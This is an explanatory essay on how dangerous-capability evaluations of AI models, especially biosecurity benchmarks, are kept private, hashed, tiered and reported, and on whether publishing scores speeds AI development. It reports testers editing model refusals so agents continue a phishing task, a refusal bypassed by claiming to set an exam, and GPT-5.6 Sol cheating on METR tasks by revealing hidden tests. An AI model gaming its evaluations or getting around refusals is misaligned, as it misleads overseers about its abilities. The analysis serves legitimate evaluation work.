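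A leak would damage the Virology Capabilities Test the most. If someone posted the answers, people and AI models with search tools could look them up. The test would stop measuring expertise, and the practical knowledge in its answers would be public.

Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) restrict access to nearly all of the 107 tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, a benchmark for AI agents that work on biological research. Sixty-one tasks are routine analyses adapted from published studies. The other 46 look ordinary but conceal a hazard, usually in an attached file. In one, a user wants to produce a protein that can be identified as a toxin only by examining its sequence. One example of each kind is public.

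There are two reasons to keep the 46 files secret. A developer could train its filters to recognise them and get an excellent score without becoming better at spotting new ones. Someone with bad intentions would also have 46 examples of how to disguise a request. The disguises often work, with refusal rates on these tasks ranging from 1% to 62% across 16 combinations of model and agent software.

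Secrecy also makes the benchmark's main finding harder to check. Wintermute and colleagues report that nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the disguised ones, and they suspect that the companies' filters react to alarming words. If so, companies are blocking honest biologists while missing real hazards. But the result depends heavily on which tasks the 14 experts wrote and how they worded them. Outsiders have only two examples from which to judge whether the routine tasks contain an unusual number of alarming words.

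Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, want more organisations to use their refusal test. It has 542 prompts, of which a model should refuse 398 and answer 144. They do not post the prompts publicly, but an organisation with a record in AI safety research can request them, and developers can use them to test models before release. They want companies to adopt a common minimum standard, which companies can't do if only one laboratory has the test. But wider sharing also gives more developers the chance to train on the prompts.

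Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that risk and keep some tasks private, or "held out", so that nobody can train a model on them. Held-out tasks help evaluators interpret changes in score like that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which correctly refused 45.5% of the hazardous prompts in May 2026 and 73.5% in July. Marshall and colleagues attribute the rise to new safeguards, and it extended across many subjects, so there is no particular reason to suspect training on the test. If a developer had trained on the prompts, however, the model would probably do much better on those than on held-out prompts of the same kind.

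Such comparisons need a lot of tasks. Suppose an evaluator divides a test at random into a shared part with $n_1$ questions and a held-out part with $n_2$, and a model gets a proportion $p_1$ of the first and $p_2$ of the second right. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance alone would typically move it, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

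With 100 questions in each part and scores of 60% and 50%, the standard error of the gap is 7 points. The 10-point gap is only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be luck. With 400 questions in each part, the standard error falls to 3.5 points, and the same gap is unlikely to be luck. Few evaluators can afford 800 expert-written questions, so most will use a smaller test, which will reveal blatant training on the shared part but may miss milder cases.

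An evaluator who tests a closed model has to send even held-out tasks to the model's developer, because the model runs on the developer's computers. Wintermute and colleagues ran every task three times with each of the 16 combinations, or 5,136 runs in total. Eight of the combinations used Anthropic's models, so the team sent each task to Anthropic about 24 times. Whether a company keeps or trains on such requests depends on its terms and on whether it follows them. Restricting access therefore protects a test from the public much better than from the companies that build the models.

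Evaluators who share tasks with vetted users also have to decide whom to trust. Marshall and colleagues discuss this problem for AI models that answer sensitive questions only for verified scientists. People can share their login details or impersonate someone else, and it is much easier to verify a person's identity than their intentions. Evaluators who share tasks face the same difficulties, and they also can't take back a file that someone has downloaded, whereas a company can close the account of a customer who misuses its model.

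### Terms for the developers being tested

SecureBio, the nonprofit where most of BioTIER's authors work, tests models for developers before release and publishes the rules it follows. It does not share its held-out tasks with any outside organisation, though the models being tested still have to attempt them. It withholds the solutions and scoring information for the other tasks in its private tests. Developers may not train on any part of a test, and they receive only overall scores.

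Reporting only overall scores makes it harder for a developer to target particular tasks. An engineer who learns that the model failed problem 17 can study that problem. If she learns only that the model scored 55%, she has to raise the score by improving its laboratory knowledge in general, so a higher score would reflect a real improvement. However, a safety team at the same company can't see which dangerous tasks the model completed, so it has less information for designing safeguards.

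SecureBio says its procedures protect against harmful misuse even if a company breaks the contract. This is plausible for the answers, since the company never has them. The ban on training is weaker, because it depends on the company's honesty and on someone noticing a violation. SecureBio regularly compares scores on held-out tasks with scores on the others, which should catch a company that trained heavily on the tasks it had seen.

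The rules also bind only the companies that accept them, so they can't restrain a thief, or a developer that finds a leaked copy and has never dealt with SecureBio. SecureBio may change or decline an evaluation if it thinks the protections are inadequate, but this precaution comes before the test and can't undo a leak.

### Markers that help developers leave a file out

SecureBio also adds canary strings to its evaluations. A canary string is a unique marker, typically a long run of random characters, that an evaluator puts in a file. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it, and the evaluator can search the web for it to find leaked copies. If a trained model can complete the string from its first few characters, its training data almost certainly included a document with that string.

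A canary string keeps a task out of training data only if the copy includes the string and the developer filters for it. The string won't appear when a student posts one question on a forum to ask for help, when someone translates the question, or when a scientific paper quotes it as an example. A model that can't complete the string may still have seen the questions. Outsiders usually can't inspect a company's training data, so they have to take its word that it removed the marked files.

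The marker does nothing to prevent misuse. Anyone who opens the file can read its contents, and anyone who knows the string can search for other copies.

### Encrypted and hashed answers

Evaluators can also encrypt a test before publishing it, so that only someone with the key can read it. If they want the public to be able to run the test, they have to publish the key too, perhaps in the same folder. Encryption still reduces accidental contamination, because programs that copy web pages in bulk don't collect the readable text. But a person who follows the instructions can decrypt the test, and so can an AI agent that finds the file and the key and can run code.

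In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposes that evaluators publish the questions in plain text and the answers as hashes. A hash is a fixed-length string calculated from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same hash, but there is no key to find and no practical way to recover the text from the hash. Websites use hashes to check passwords without storing them. To grade a model, the tester hashes its answer and checks whether the result matches the published hash.

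The method also limits how many people know the answers. Several experts write questions and hash their own answers. An auditor sends each expert the questions the others wrote, and the experts return hashed answers. The auditor, who never sees a readable answer, keeps a question for the published set only if enough experts answered it independently and their hashes match.

Answers have to match exactly, because changing one letter produces a different hash. Hashing therefore suits questions that ask for something like the standard name of a chemical. It would fail on the yeast problems, where "contaminated with bacteria" and "bacterial contamination" mean the same thing but have different hashes. Troubleshooting questions are the hardest to hash, and they are also the ones that would teach an attacker the most.

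An attacker can still guess. He hashes one possible answer after another until he gets a match. If there are $N$ possible answers, each guess takes $t$ seconds and he has $P$ processors, he can try all of them in

$$T = \frac{N\,t}{P}$$

seconds, and on average he will find the answer in about half that time. Evaluators can choose a deliberately slow calculation to raise $t$. Bricman describes settings that take about a minute per guess on one core of an ordinary processor. They also use a lot of memory, which makes it more expensive to run many guesses at once. The table shows how long it takes to try every answer.

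| Possible answers | 1 second per guess, 1 processor | 1 second per guess, 1,000 processors | 1 minute per guess, 1 processor | 1 minute per guess, 1,000 processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 seconds | 1 second | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 10 seconds | 6.9 days | 10 minutes |
| 1 million | 11.6 days | 17 minutes | 1.9 years | 16.7 hours |
| 1 billion | 31.7 years | 11.6 days | 1,900 years | 1.9 years |

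These times are for one question. Bricman has the experts combine each question with its answer before hashing, so an attacker can't use one list of hashes for the whole test and has to start again for each question.

Even so, hashing is useless for multiple-choice tests. If Li and colleagues had published their 4,157 questions with the four options visible and the correct answers hashed so that each guess took a minute to check, one processor could have recovered every answer in less than 12 days. The delay only helps when a question has a very large number of plausible answers.

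AI models weaken the protection further because they can rank the guesses by likelihood. Even a model that fails the test can help an attacker this way. Suppose there are a million possible answers and a model's first choice is wrong, but the correct answer is among its hundred best guesses. The attacker then needs at most 100 minutes on one processor instead of 1.9 years.

Bricman replies that the aim is to make an attack resource-intensive, not impossible, and that a model that comes that close already has some of the knowledge. But Bricman concedes that the attacker still learns which of the hundred guesses is right.

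A developer can also use the hashes to grade a model's answers during training. Comparing hashes shows only whether an answer is right or wrong, with no credit for getting close, so a model that never answers correctly has nothing to learn from. The slow hash calculation is another obstacle, though a small one for a large company. If a model makes eight attempts at each of 60 questions in each of 100 rounds of training, the developer needs 48,000 checks. At a minute each, the checks take 33 days on one processor or 48 minutes on a thousand.

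Bricman considers a future version that would reveal only how many answers were correct, much as SecureBio reports only overall scores. The attacker could still check individual answers by changing one and submitting the set again. If the total falls, the old answer was right. SecureBio is less exposed to this attack because it runs the tests itself and can decline to repeat them.

Hashing the answers protects fairly well against contamination. The published file doesn't expose the answers to a model trained on it, although the training data may include some from elsewhere if people solve the questions and post their solutions. Hashing doesn't stop a developer who runs the test alone from lying about the score.

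Hashing the answers only partly protects against misuse because the questions remain readable, which poses an attention hazard. Bricman quotes a 2004 article about the contents of an al-Qaeda computer. According to the quoted passage, the group became interested in biological weapons only after its enemies had repeatedly said how simple such weapons were to produce. Hashing might even make the questions more attractive, since some people will treat them as a puzzle.

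Bricman suggests publishing a very large set of questions in which only some matter, so that attackers waste effort on the decoys. The decoys also make scores harder to interpret. If 10 questions in 100 are sensitive, a model could score 90% and miss all of them, or score 10% by getting only those right. Bricman thinks both outcomes are very unlikely, but less extreme versions are not. The evaluators could score the ten sensitive questions separately, but they would have to keep secret which questions those were. Anyone else who ran the test would then get a total without knowing how much of it came from the decoys.

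## Deciding which results and methods to report

An evaluator who keeps every task private still has to decide what to disclose about the score, the method that produced it, and the problems testers usually notice along the way. The evaluator could share each of these with the public, with a small group of experts, or only with the developer, either immediately or after someone has fixed the problem.

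Suppose the developer from the yeast example practises its reporting rules on a harmless subject by pretending that sourdough is dangerous. Its staff train the model to refuse questions about sourdough starters, then write 60 problems about starters that have died. With its refusals removed and a scaffold around it, the model scores 55%, against 70% for professional bakers. It does best on starters killed by cold, solving 9 out of 10. One tester also discovers that the model with its refusals intact will answer any question about sourdough if the user claims to be setting an exam for baking students.

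### Sorting findings by audience

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) divides the contents of a biology evaluation into three tiers. The Forum is an association of AI developers, and the tiers reflect its members' early thinking after discussions with experts. Under its precautionary approach, information goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it won't create an information or attention hazard.

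The table shows the main contents of each tier and where the sourdough findings would go. A star marks items whose tier can change with the result.

| Tier | Who receives it | Main contents | Sourdough findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, general field, outline of methods, models tested\*, example tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\*, limitations | The 55% score, the bakers' 70%, and one problem with the sensitive words blacked out |
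| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors | Full threat model\*, detailed methods, detailed results\*, outline of scaffolds and fine-tuning\* | The 9 out of 10 on cold starters, and a description of the scaffold |
| Private | The developer, the evaluator, sometimes government | Specific weaknesses of a model\*, training data, private datasets | The exam trick, the fine-tuning examples and the 60 problems |

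Some items are starred because the same kind of fact can be harmless in one evaluation and hazardous in another. For example, evaluators should normally name the model they tested, but the Forum advises against drawing attention to one that is especially good at producing harmful information and has poor safeguards. The exam trick can leave the private tier once the developer has fixed the weakness, or after a set period such as 12 months. Until then, the testers could tell the trusted group that a model has such a weakness without revealing which model or which trick.

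Many of the Forum's experts wanted developers to publish how they had enhanced a model during elicitation, but there was too little agreement to put this in the public tier. As a compromise, a public report might give the number of hours spent on elicitation, or general principles such as the use of tools, with the remaining details shared only with the trusted group. Restricting details to this group protects against misuse much better than against capability spillover, because the group includes other AI developers.

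The tiers also allow more disclosure of reassuring results than of alarming ones. Some experts want developers to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, partly so that outsiders can check the claim. If a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. This helps contain the hazard, but makes alarming results harder for outsiders to examine than reassuring ones. An unusually sparse report could also lead an attentive attacker to suspect that the model is worth trying.

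### Scoring the hazard

The Forum's tiers depend mostly on the kind of information a finding contains. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) try to score how dangerous a finding would be to release. They wrote it for a biosecurity centre at RAND, an American research institute. The centre needed a way to decide what to publish from its own work.

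The framework has two forms. Researchers submit the first with their project proposal, and filling it in usually takes less than half an hour. It covers what hazardous information the project might produce, who could exploit it, and what benefits would be lost if nobody did the research or released it. The second form has 16 more detailed questions and takes about an hour. The team completes it within eight weeks of starting the project and no later than its midpoint, then repeats both forms before publication. If the review happens early, the organisation can still avoid producing the finding.

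Four answers on the second form rate the likelihood of harm from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain), and another four rate the consequences from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The team averages each group, derives what the framework calls an "anchored" score from each average, and looks up the two scores in a five-by-five grid.

Suppose the sourdough team gives likelihood scores of 4, 3, 3 and 2, which average 3, and consequence scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1, which average 2. If the anchored scores are also 3 and 2, the result falls in the grid's intermediate group. Each group has its own recommendation.

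| Risk group | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed with no restrictions |
| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without hazardous parts such as the methods or sensitive datasets |
| High | Proceed, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not conduct the research |

Following either approach would mean publishing the 55% score and withholding the 60 problems. The RAND recommendation might also mean removing the method entirely, whereas the Forum would publish it in outline. An outline seems better here, because readers can't interpret the score without knowing that the model had a scaffold and did not refuse.

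Atanda and colleagues warn that the grid is crude, especially for unlikely disasters. It gives a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance of harm the same likelihood score. If misuse of a finding would injure 100,000 people, the expected number of injuries is 10 at the lower chance and 1,000 at the higher. They recommend more direct calculations for such cases. An average can also hide one alarming answer, since scores of 1, 1, 1 and 5 have the same average as four 2s. The organisation's leaders therefore read the written answers as well.

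The people who score the project also want to publish it. The leaders can convene a panel that includes outside experts to advise them, but the organisation still makes the final decision. The framework makes that decision more orderly and leaves a record of the reasons, but it can't make the organisation impartial about its own work.

### What evaluators have published

ARC Evals faced this decision in 2023, before either set of guidelines existed. It had tested whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes four agents built from GPT-4 and Claude, along with 12 tasks that ranged from finding a password in a computer's files to carrying out a phishing attack on a volunteer. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

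In a note added to *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* on 1 August 2023, Christiano wrote that ARC Evals' newly published account left out transcripts, details of the agents and detailed discussion of their strengths and weaknesses. He thought the team should eventually share such material much more freely.

That winter's version of the paper explains the agents' general structure, summarises one phishing attempt that took more than 100 actions, and links to full specifications of the tasks. Kinniment and colleagues still withheld the agents' code, although they did not consider the design a major technical contribution.

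They openly described how they handled refusals. When a model declined to continue, a person edited the refusal into a statement that it would make a plan, which was usually enough to get it to continue. The phishing attempt needed ten such edits, in about 6% of the agent's actions. Under the Forum's later guidelines, this technique would arguably count as a specific weakness to keep private. It was probably a small hazard in 2023, because even an agent that never refused could do little.

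The missing code mattered more to anyone who wanted to check the conclusion. Kinniment and colleagues point out that the same models could become more dangerous with better scaffolds or fine-tuning. A reader who can't run the agents can't easily tell how much of their failure was due to the models and how much to the software. A competent engineer could build something similar to the simplest agent from its description, but if the copy did better or worse, nobody would know why.

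ARC Evals published its tasks and withheld its agents. SecureBio did almost the opposite in its 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It keeps most of its questions private, but it names the standard agent software it used and describes the tools available to the model. Both choices make sense. One ARC Evals task was to set up a Bitcoin wallet, and instructions for that are already public, but an agent that does such things reliably would have been worth copying. In biology, the questions themselves are more sensitive.

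SecureBio tested two versions of the model before its release, with the company's biological content filters switched off. The later version scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than every expert who had taken it. The report gives margins of error and refusal rates, and outlines a nine-task test in which the model uses specialised biological software. It describes each task's general aim, tools and scoring method, but does not give the specific biological goal.

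The model's refusals sometimes contained part of the answer. In one quoted example, it declines to recommend software for a dual-use purpose, then lists several programs, including correct answers. SecureBio replaced the purpose and the program names with bracketed descriptions. On another task, the model said it was refusing in every run and still earned points.

SecureBio was more open than the Forum's tiers suggest. It publicly named the model and described a weakness in its safeguards, but did not publish the prompts. Someone planning misuse might learn to read past the first sentence of a refusal, but anyone who asked the model would probably work that out anyway. Customers, regulators and competing developers learn that a count of refusals can overstate a model's safety, which they need to know to interpret almost any refusal test.

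### Omissions that protect nobody

Developers' reports often omit details that would not help an attacker. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, companies and elsewhere before proposing *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. Its 28 criteria cover details such as the number of questions, how graders scored the answers and how people did on the same test.

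*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports all appeared in spring 2025, before the standard existed, and were among the most detailed of their time. Together they satisfied 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, but any one evaluation usually satisfied far fewer. None gave an example test question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would show the developer's conclusion to be wrong.

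All three researchers had helped write the standard, so they were unlikely to think its demands unreasonable. But to guard against careless scoring, two people assessed most of the evaluations separately, all three then discussed the judgements, and they invited the companies to object.

A percentage score is a poor substitute for an explanation of the test, because the test's format can change how models compare. The o3 report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which a model chose one correct answer from several. SecureBio later recommended a harder format, in which the model must find every correct answer, and on that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden real progress. OpenAI disclosed the format it used, and it could not have compared its method with a recommendation that SecureBio had not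 yet published.

Google DeepMind's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favored the model because the experts had taken the harder version of the test. Even so, readers of the original chart could not tell from it that the model performed at about the level of experts. Leaving out the experts' scores did nothing to prevent misuse, since they were already public.

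Example questions need more care. Anthropic reported results from a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested simple facts or planning. McCaslin and colleagues offer a good model for redacting an example question. They black out the pathogen and the procedure but show the form of the question, the approximate length of each missing passage and the question's difficulty compared with the rest of the test. Readers can then judge how demanding the test is without learning how to carry out the procedure.

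A sensible default is to publish tasks and methods in most fields. In biology and similarly hazardous fields, evaluators can instead offer them to governments, auditors and other laboratories, and publish only a small sample. The sample should be close to random, because a developer that chooses its own examples can make the test look harder, or safer to publish, than it is.

### When safety and commercial reasons coincide

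Outsiders who can't see an evaluation can't repeat it, find mistakes in it or show that a different method gives a different answer. They also have to trust the developer's stated reasons for withholding information. McCaslin and colleagues say the drug company Merck purposely obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. An AI developer that did the same could give a more respectable excuse than Merck could, which is that the data might help someone make a weapon.

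Under the Forum's guidelines, training data should stay private because of misuse risks and "proprietary concerns", and detailed methods may go only to trusted networks if they are too sensitive or proprietary to publish. Misuse risks and proprietary concerns may both be good reasons to withhold information, but a reader who sees a gap in a report can't tell which one applies.

The law also lets developers withhold information for both commercial and safety reasons. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety documents but lets them make redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, companies can publish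 summaries that leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards, while the EU's AI Office receives a fuller report. A justification helps readers most when it separates commercial reasons from safety reasons. For example, "We removed three pathogen names and the price we paid for laboratory time" is much more useful than "we removed sensitive information".

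When a company withholds an elicitation method, a label giving the reason can't completely separate safety motives from commercial ones. Keeping a powerful scaffold secret avoids speeding up rivals, which is both a safety reason and a strong business reason. Even an honest company might find it hard to say which reason was decisive.

A developer that keeps its scaffold secret can still give readers some evidence of how good it is by running the same model on a public benchmark with its own scaffold and with the best open one, then publishing both scores. If the private scaffold does much worse, the developer has probably underestimated what its model can do on the dangerous tasks too. A good score is weaker evidence, because a scaffold that works well for programming may work poorly for biology.

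Timing also affects a report's value. Companies commonly publish their evaluation results alongside the model, so outside experts can object only after the release decision. If the critics are right, a company can still restrict a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall an open-weight model. Outsiders therefore need to see the evidence on open-weight models before the decision is made.

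### Letting a few outsiders see the rest

When details are too hazardous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that party's statement in the report. In the sourdough case, an outside baker might read all 60 problems and confirm that they cover the usual causes of death, that the blacked-out words were sensitive, and that the 55% is correct. Reed and colleagues gave credit for withheld details when a report included such a statement.

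The statement's value depends on what the outsider saw. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of information a company might give external evaluators about its own tests. At the lowest level, the company makes assertions about its results, perhaps by answering yes-or-no questions. OpenAI, for instance, assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones. With more disclosure, evaluators learn the methods, sample size and margins of error. With full disclosure, they read the complete internal reports and the transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave.

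OpenAI's assurance to METR could have alerted METR to a disagreement, but because it came from the company under examination, it is much weaker evidence than a statement from someone who has read the internal results independently. Transcripts are especially valuable to an independent reader because they can show whether a model failed for lack of ability or because the testers made a mistake.

Transcripts can also contain hazardous biological details or ways around a company's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues suggest removing sensitive passages that aren't central to the result and sharing the rest with evaluators under restrictions already used in other industries. Evaluators might read documents in a room at the company, or use temporary accounts that expire and record which files they open. Confidentiality agreements can forbid them to pass anything on, but an agreement that is too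 broad could also prevent them from telling the public that a company's summary is misleading.

Evaluators working under these arrangements still remember what they learn. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who tests models for several companies may inadvertently carry know-how from one to another. Even a careful tester who has seen a clever scaffold at one laboratory will find it hard to build a worse one on purpose at the next. Wider access for evaluators can therefore reduce the drawbacks of secrecy while adding a little to capability spillover.

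Evaluators also need time to use what they receive. Charnock and colleagues cite the EU code, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. SecureBio had access to the GPT-5.5 versions from 2 to 9 April 2026. If a company shares a thousand pages of internal results for a week, the evaluators may get through very few of them.

### Proving a claim before releasing it

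An evaluator may want to prove that it has found something before it can safely say what it found. Suppose it finds a serious flaw in a popular program. If it publishes the details, attackers can use them before the program's maintainers fix the flaw. If it announces only that the flaw exists, readers can't tell whether the claim is true or whether the evaluator will later change its account without saying so.

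A hash commitment solves part of this problem. It uses the same kind of hash as Bricman's scheme for hiding answers, from which nobody can practically recover the text. The evaluator writes a full description of the flaw, $m$, and generates a long random string, $r$. It joins the two and publishes only the hash:

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

Once the maintainers have fixed the flaw, the evaluator publishes $r$ and $m$. Anyone can then check that their hash matches $c$. Nobody can feasibly find a different description with the same hash, so a match proves that the evaluator had this exact text when it published $c$.

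The random string $r$ prevents guessing. Suppose the sourdough team commits to a danger threshold before the test, so that nobody can accuse it of moving the threshold afterwards. If the threshold is a whole-number percentage, it has only 101 possible values, and without $r$ a rival could hash them all in an instant. If $r$ consists of 128 random bits, there are about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible strings to try with each percentage. At a trillion guesses a second, trying them all for one percentage would take about ten billion billion years.

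Until the evaluator reveals the text, the hash shows only that the evaluator has committed to some text. That text might be mistaken or describe a trivial flaw. A dishonest team could also publish 101 commitments, one for each possible threshold, and later reveal only the convenient one. To prevent this, evaluators can number their commitments, state in advance what each is about, and promise to reveal them all by a certain date.

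That promise is harder to make in biology, where a finding may remain hazardous for many years. The developer can instead give $r$ and $m$ to an independent reviewer, who recalculates the hash and publicly confirms that it matches. If two governments each do this, they know the developer has shown them both the same document.

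## Estimates of whether the benefits exceed the acceleration

Even if an evaluator withholds every task and method, publishing a score can attract investment or alarm a competitor. Suppose an evaluator reports that a new model solves 70% of the yeast problems, as many as trained technicians do. An investor who had thought such models were years away puts money into a company that builds them, and the company spends it on chips. A rival developer whose model solves 40% shortens its safety tests to release its next model two months earlier.

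### From a score to investment and rivalry

The best-known example is METR's time-horizon chart. METR pays software developers to carry out tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. The chart shows the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that the leading agents can complete reliably. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article, reports that this length doubled about every seven months over the whole period and every three to four months more recently.

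According to the article, Wall Street investors study the chart closely, and OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for higher scores on it. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope that the line will keep rising. The writer thinks it may be only a slight exaggeration to say that the chart is holding up the global stock market.

This is a journalist's impression and doesn't establish that the chart caused any of the spending. An investor may cite the chart to justify a decision already made, and companies selling similar products would compete on another score if this one didn't exist. But even a small effect could involve a lot of money. If companies spend $300 billion in a year and the chart accounts for 0.1% of that, its effect is $300 million, far more than a nonprofit with 30 staff could spend on AI development. If AI progress rose in proportion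 to spending, the extra money would bring it forward by about nine hours over the year. The true gain would probably be smaller, since each additional dollar tends to buy less progress than the last.

Honest reporting of evaluation results can also discourage investment. In a 2025 trial, METR found that developers who thought AI tools made them about 20% faster were 19% slower, and sceptics took this as proof that AI coding was mostly hype. METR later estimated that the tools were by then probably making developers about 20% faster. METR's best-known chart, however, has mostly given investors reasons for optimism.

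People also read more into the chart than it contains. Its tasks cover only programming and AI research, yet The Star describes executives who changed their companies' strategies because AI might eventually replace whole departments. When people invest because they misread the chart, their money accelerates AI development without the better understanding that was supposed to justify the acceleration.

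### Christiano's guess, and the value of a day

Paul Christiano expected most of the acceleration to come through interest and investment. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he argues that recent progress had come mainly from larger models and more efficient training, and had depended little on detailed knowledge of what models could do. His "wild guess" is that the benefits of sharing such information are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from the acceleration. He thinks realistic improvements in understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent.

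He thinks the acceleration is small for several reasons. The people most eager to build powerful AI were already short of computing power, money and trained scientists, so making more people eager would add less and less. Governments and companies' safety policies, by contrast, respond to clear, widely accepted evidence. People who work with models every day already have a good sense of what the models can do, so published measurements mainly inform everyone else. He also doubts that many inventions depend on a single publication, since people independently discovered step-by-step reasoning several times within two months of GPT-3's release.

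His most unusual reason is that early progress slows later progress, because it uses up easy improvements that somebody would otherwise have made later. Suppose AI systems would become powerful enough to alarm governments on day 1,000 and dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe on day 2,000. If a publication shortens the first stage by one day and the second stage then takes half a day longer, the systems alarm governments on day 999 and become dangerous on day 1,999.5. The world loses a day of preparation with weak systems and gains half a day with powerful ones.

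Christiano thinks a day in the later period is worth more, because researchers can then study failures in systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and because governments respond to what AI can already do. If $r$ is the number of days returned for each day gained now, and $v$ is the value of a later day compared with a present one, then

$$\text{net cost per day of acceleration} = 1 - rv$$

He guesses that $r$ is 0.5 and $v$ is about 2, though he is sympathetic to values of $r$ from 0 to 0.9. The table also includes other values of $v$ and a negative value of $r$. A negative $r$ would mean that a day gained now also speeds up later progress.

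| Days returned ($r$) | Later day worth the same ($v = 1$) | Worth twice as much ($v = 2$) | Worth three times as much ($v = 3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −1.7 |

With Christiano's central guesses, the net loss from acceleration is exactly zero. If no time is recovered, each day of acceleration loses a full day. If 0.9 days are recovered, it produces a net benefit worth 0.8 of a present day. The sign is very sensitive to guesses that nobody can make precisely, since changing the recovered time from 0.4 to 0.6 days turns a small net loss into a small net benefit.

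If a later day is worth $v$ times as much as a present one, acceleration breaks even when each day lost now returns $r = 1/v$ days later. For example, if a later day were worth four times as much, a return of a quarter of a day would be enough. Christiano calls the exchange "probably" a good one because he thinks a later day may be worth much more than two present ones. But he is ambivalent about deliberately speeding up agents, and he regards more investment in AI generally as harmful, though much less so than many people fear.

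His figure of 5 to 10 can't come from the calculation, because dividing the benefits by the harm would be meaningless if acceleration did no harm. The ratio is a separate overall judgement that includes his other reasons for thinking the harm is small. It also leaves out most of hazard disclosure, because he was writing mainly about the risk that AI systems take control from people. An evaluator who accepts his ratio still has to ask whether a published task would help someone make a weapon.

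### The premises three years later

Christiano's figure of 0.5 was for improvements to agents built from language models. He was considering a situation in which companies spent billions on larger models but only millions on agents. Many cheap improvements to agents would then remain to be made, and making some of them early would leave fewer for later.

In a footnote, he explains why this can't be true of everything. Speeding up every kind of progress by one day makes powerful AI arrive exactly one day sooner, so the average return across all kinds must be zero. He expects returns to be negative in heavily funded areas and positive in neglected ones.

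Agents are no longer neglected, since Anthropic, Baidu and Huawei have all built them. OpenAI's attempts to improve its hacking version of gpt-oss with better agent methods added at most four points, as one would expect if developers had already made most of the easy improvements. The return on a new agent design is therefore probably well below 0.5. It may still be positive, because Christiano thought the return on software work in general was above zero.

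He put improvements in the amount and quality of computing power at "well below 0", and according to The Star, much of the money has gone into data centres and chips. He did argue that a company that buys up the available chips gets a boost it can't easily repeat. But a new chip factory keeps producing chips for later models. His reasoning may therefore be least reassuring about acceleration through investment.

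Some people expect momentum, with faster progress now leading to faster progress later. Christiano disagreed, and thought the previous ten years of AI supported his view. If each record on the time-horizon chart attracts money for the next one, that fits the momentum view better, at least in the short run.

Christiano doesn't say what net cost his estimate of 5 to 10 assumes, but 0.25 for each day of acceleration can serve as an illustration. With a return of zero, the cost would rise to 1 and the ratio would fall to between 1.25 and 2.5, so sharing would still do more good than harm. If the return is −0.5 and a later day is worth two present ones, the cost is 2 and the ratio is between about 0.6 and 1.25, so sharing could do either more good or more harm. On these numbers, his conclusion becomes doubtful only when early progress speeds up later progress.

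He also thought that agents were an unusually safe kind of AI. The agents he had in mind would take one step at a time, each of which a person would approve of, explain themselves in language people could read, and have no numerical goal to exploit. He therefore expected that agents might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the grader or the task.

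OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appears to contradict that expectation. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

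The cheating also made the model's abilities hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate depended on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
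| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

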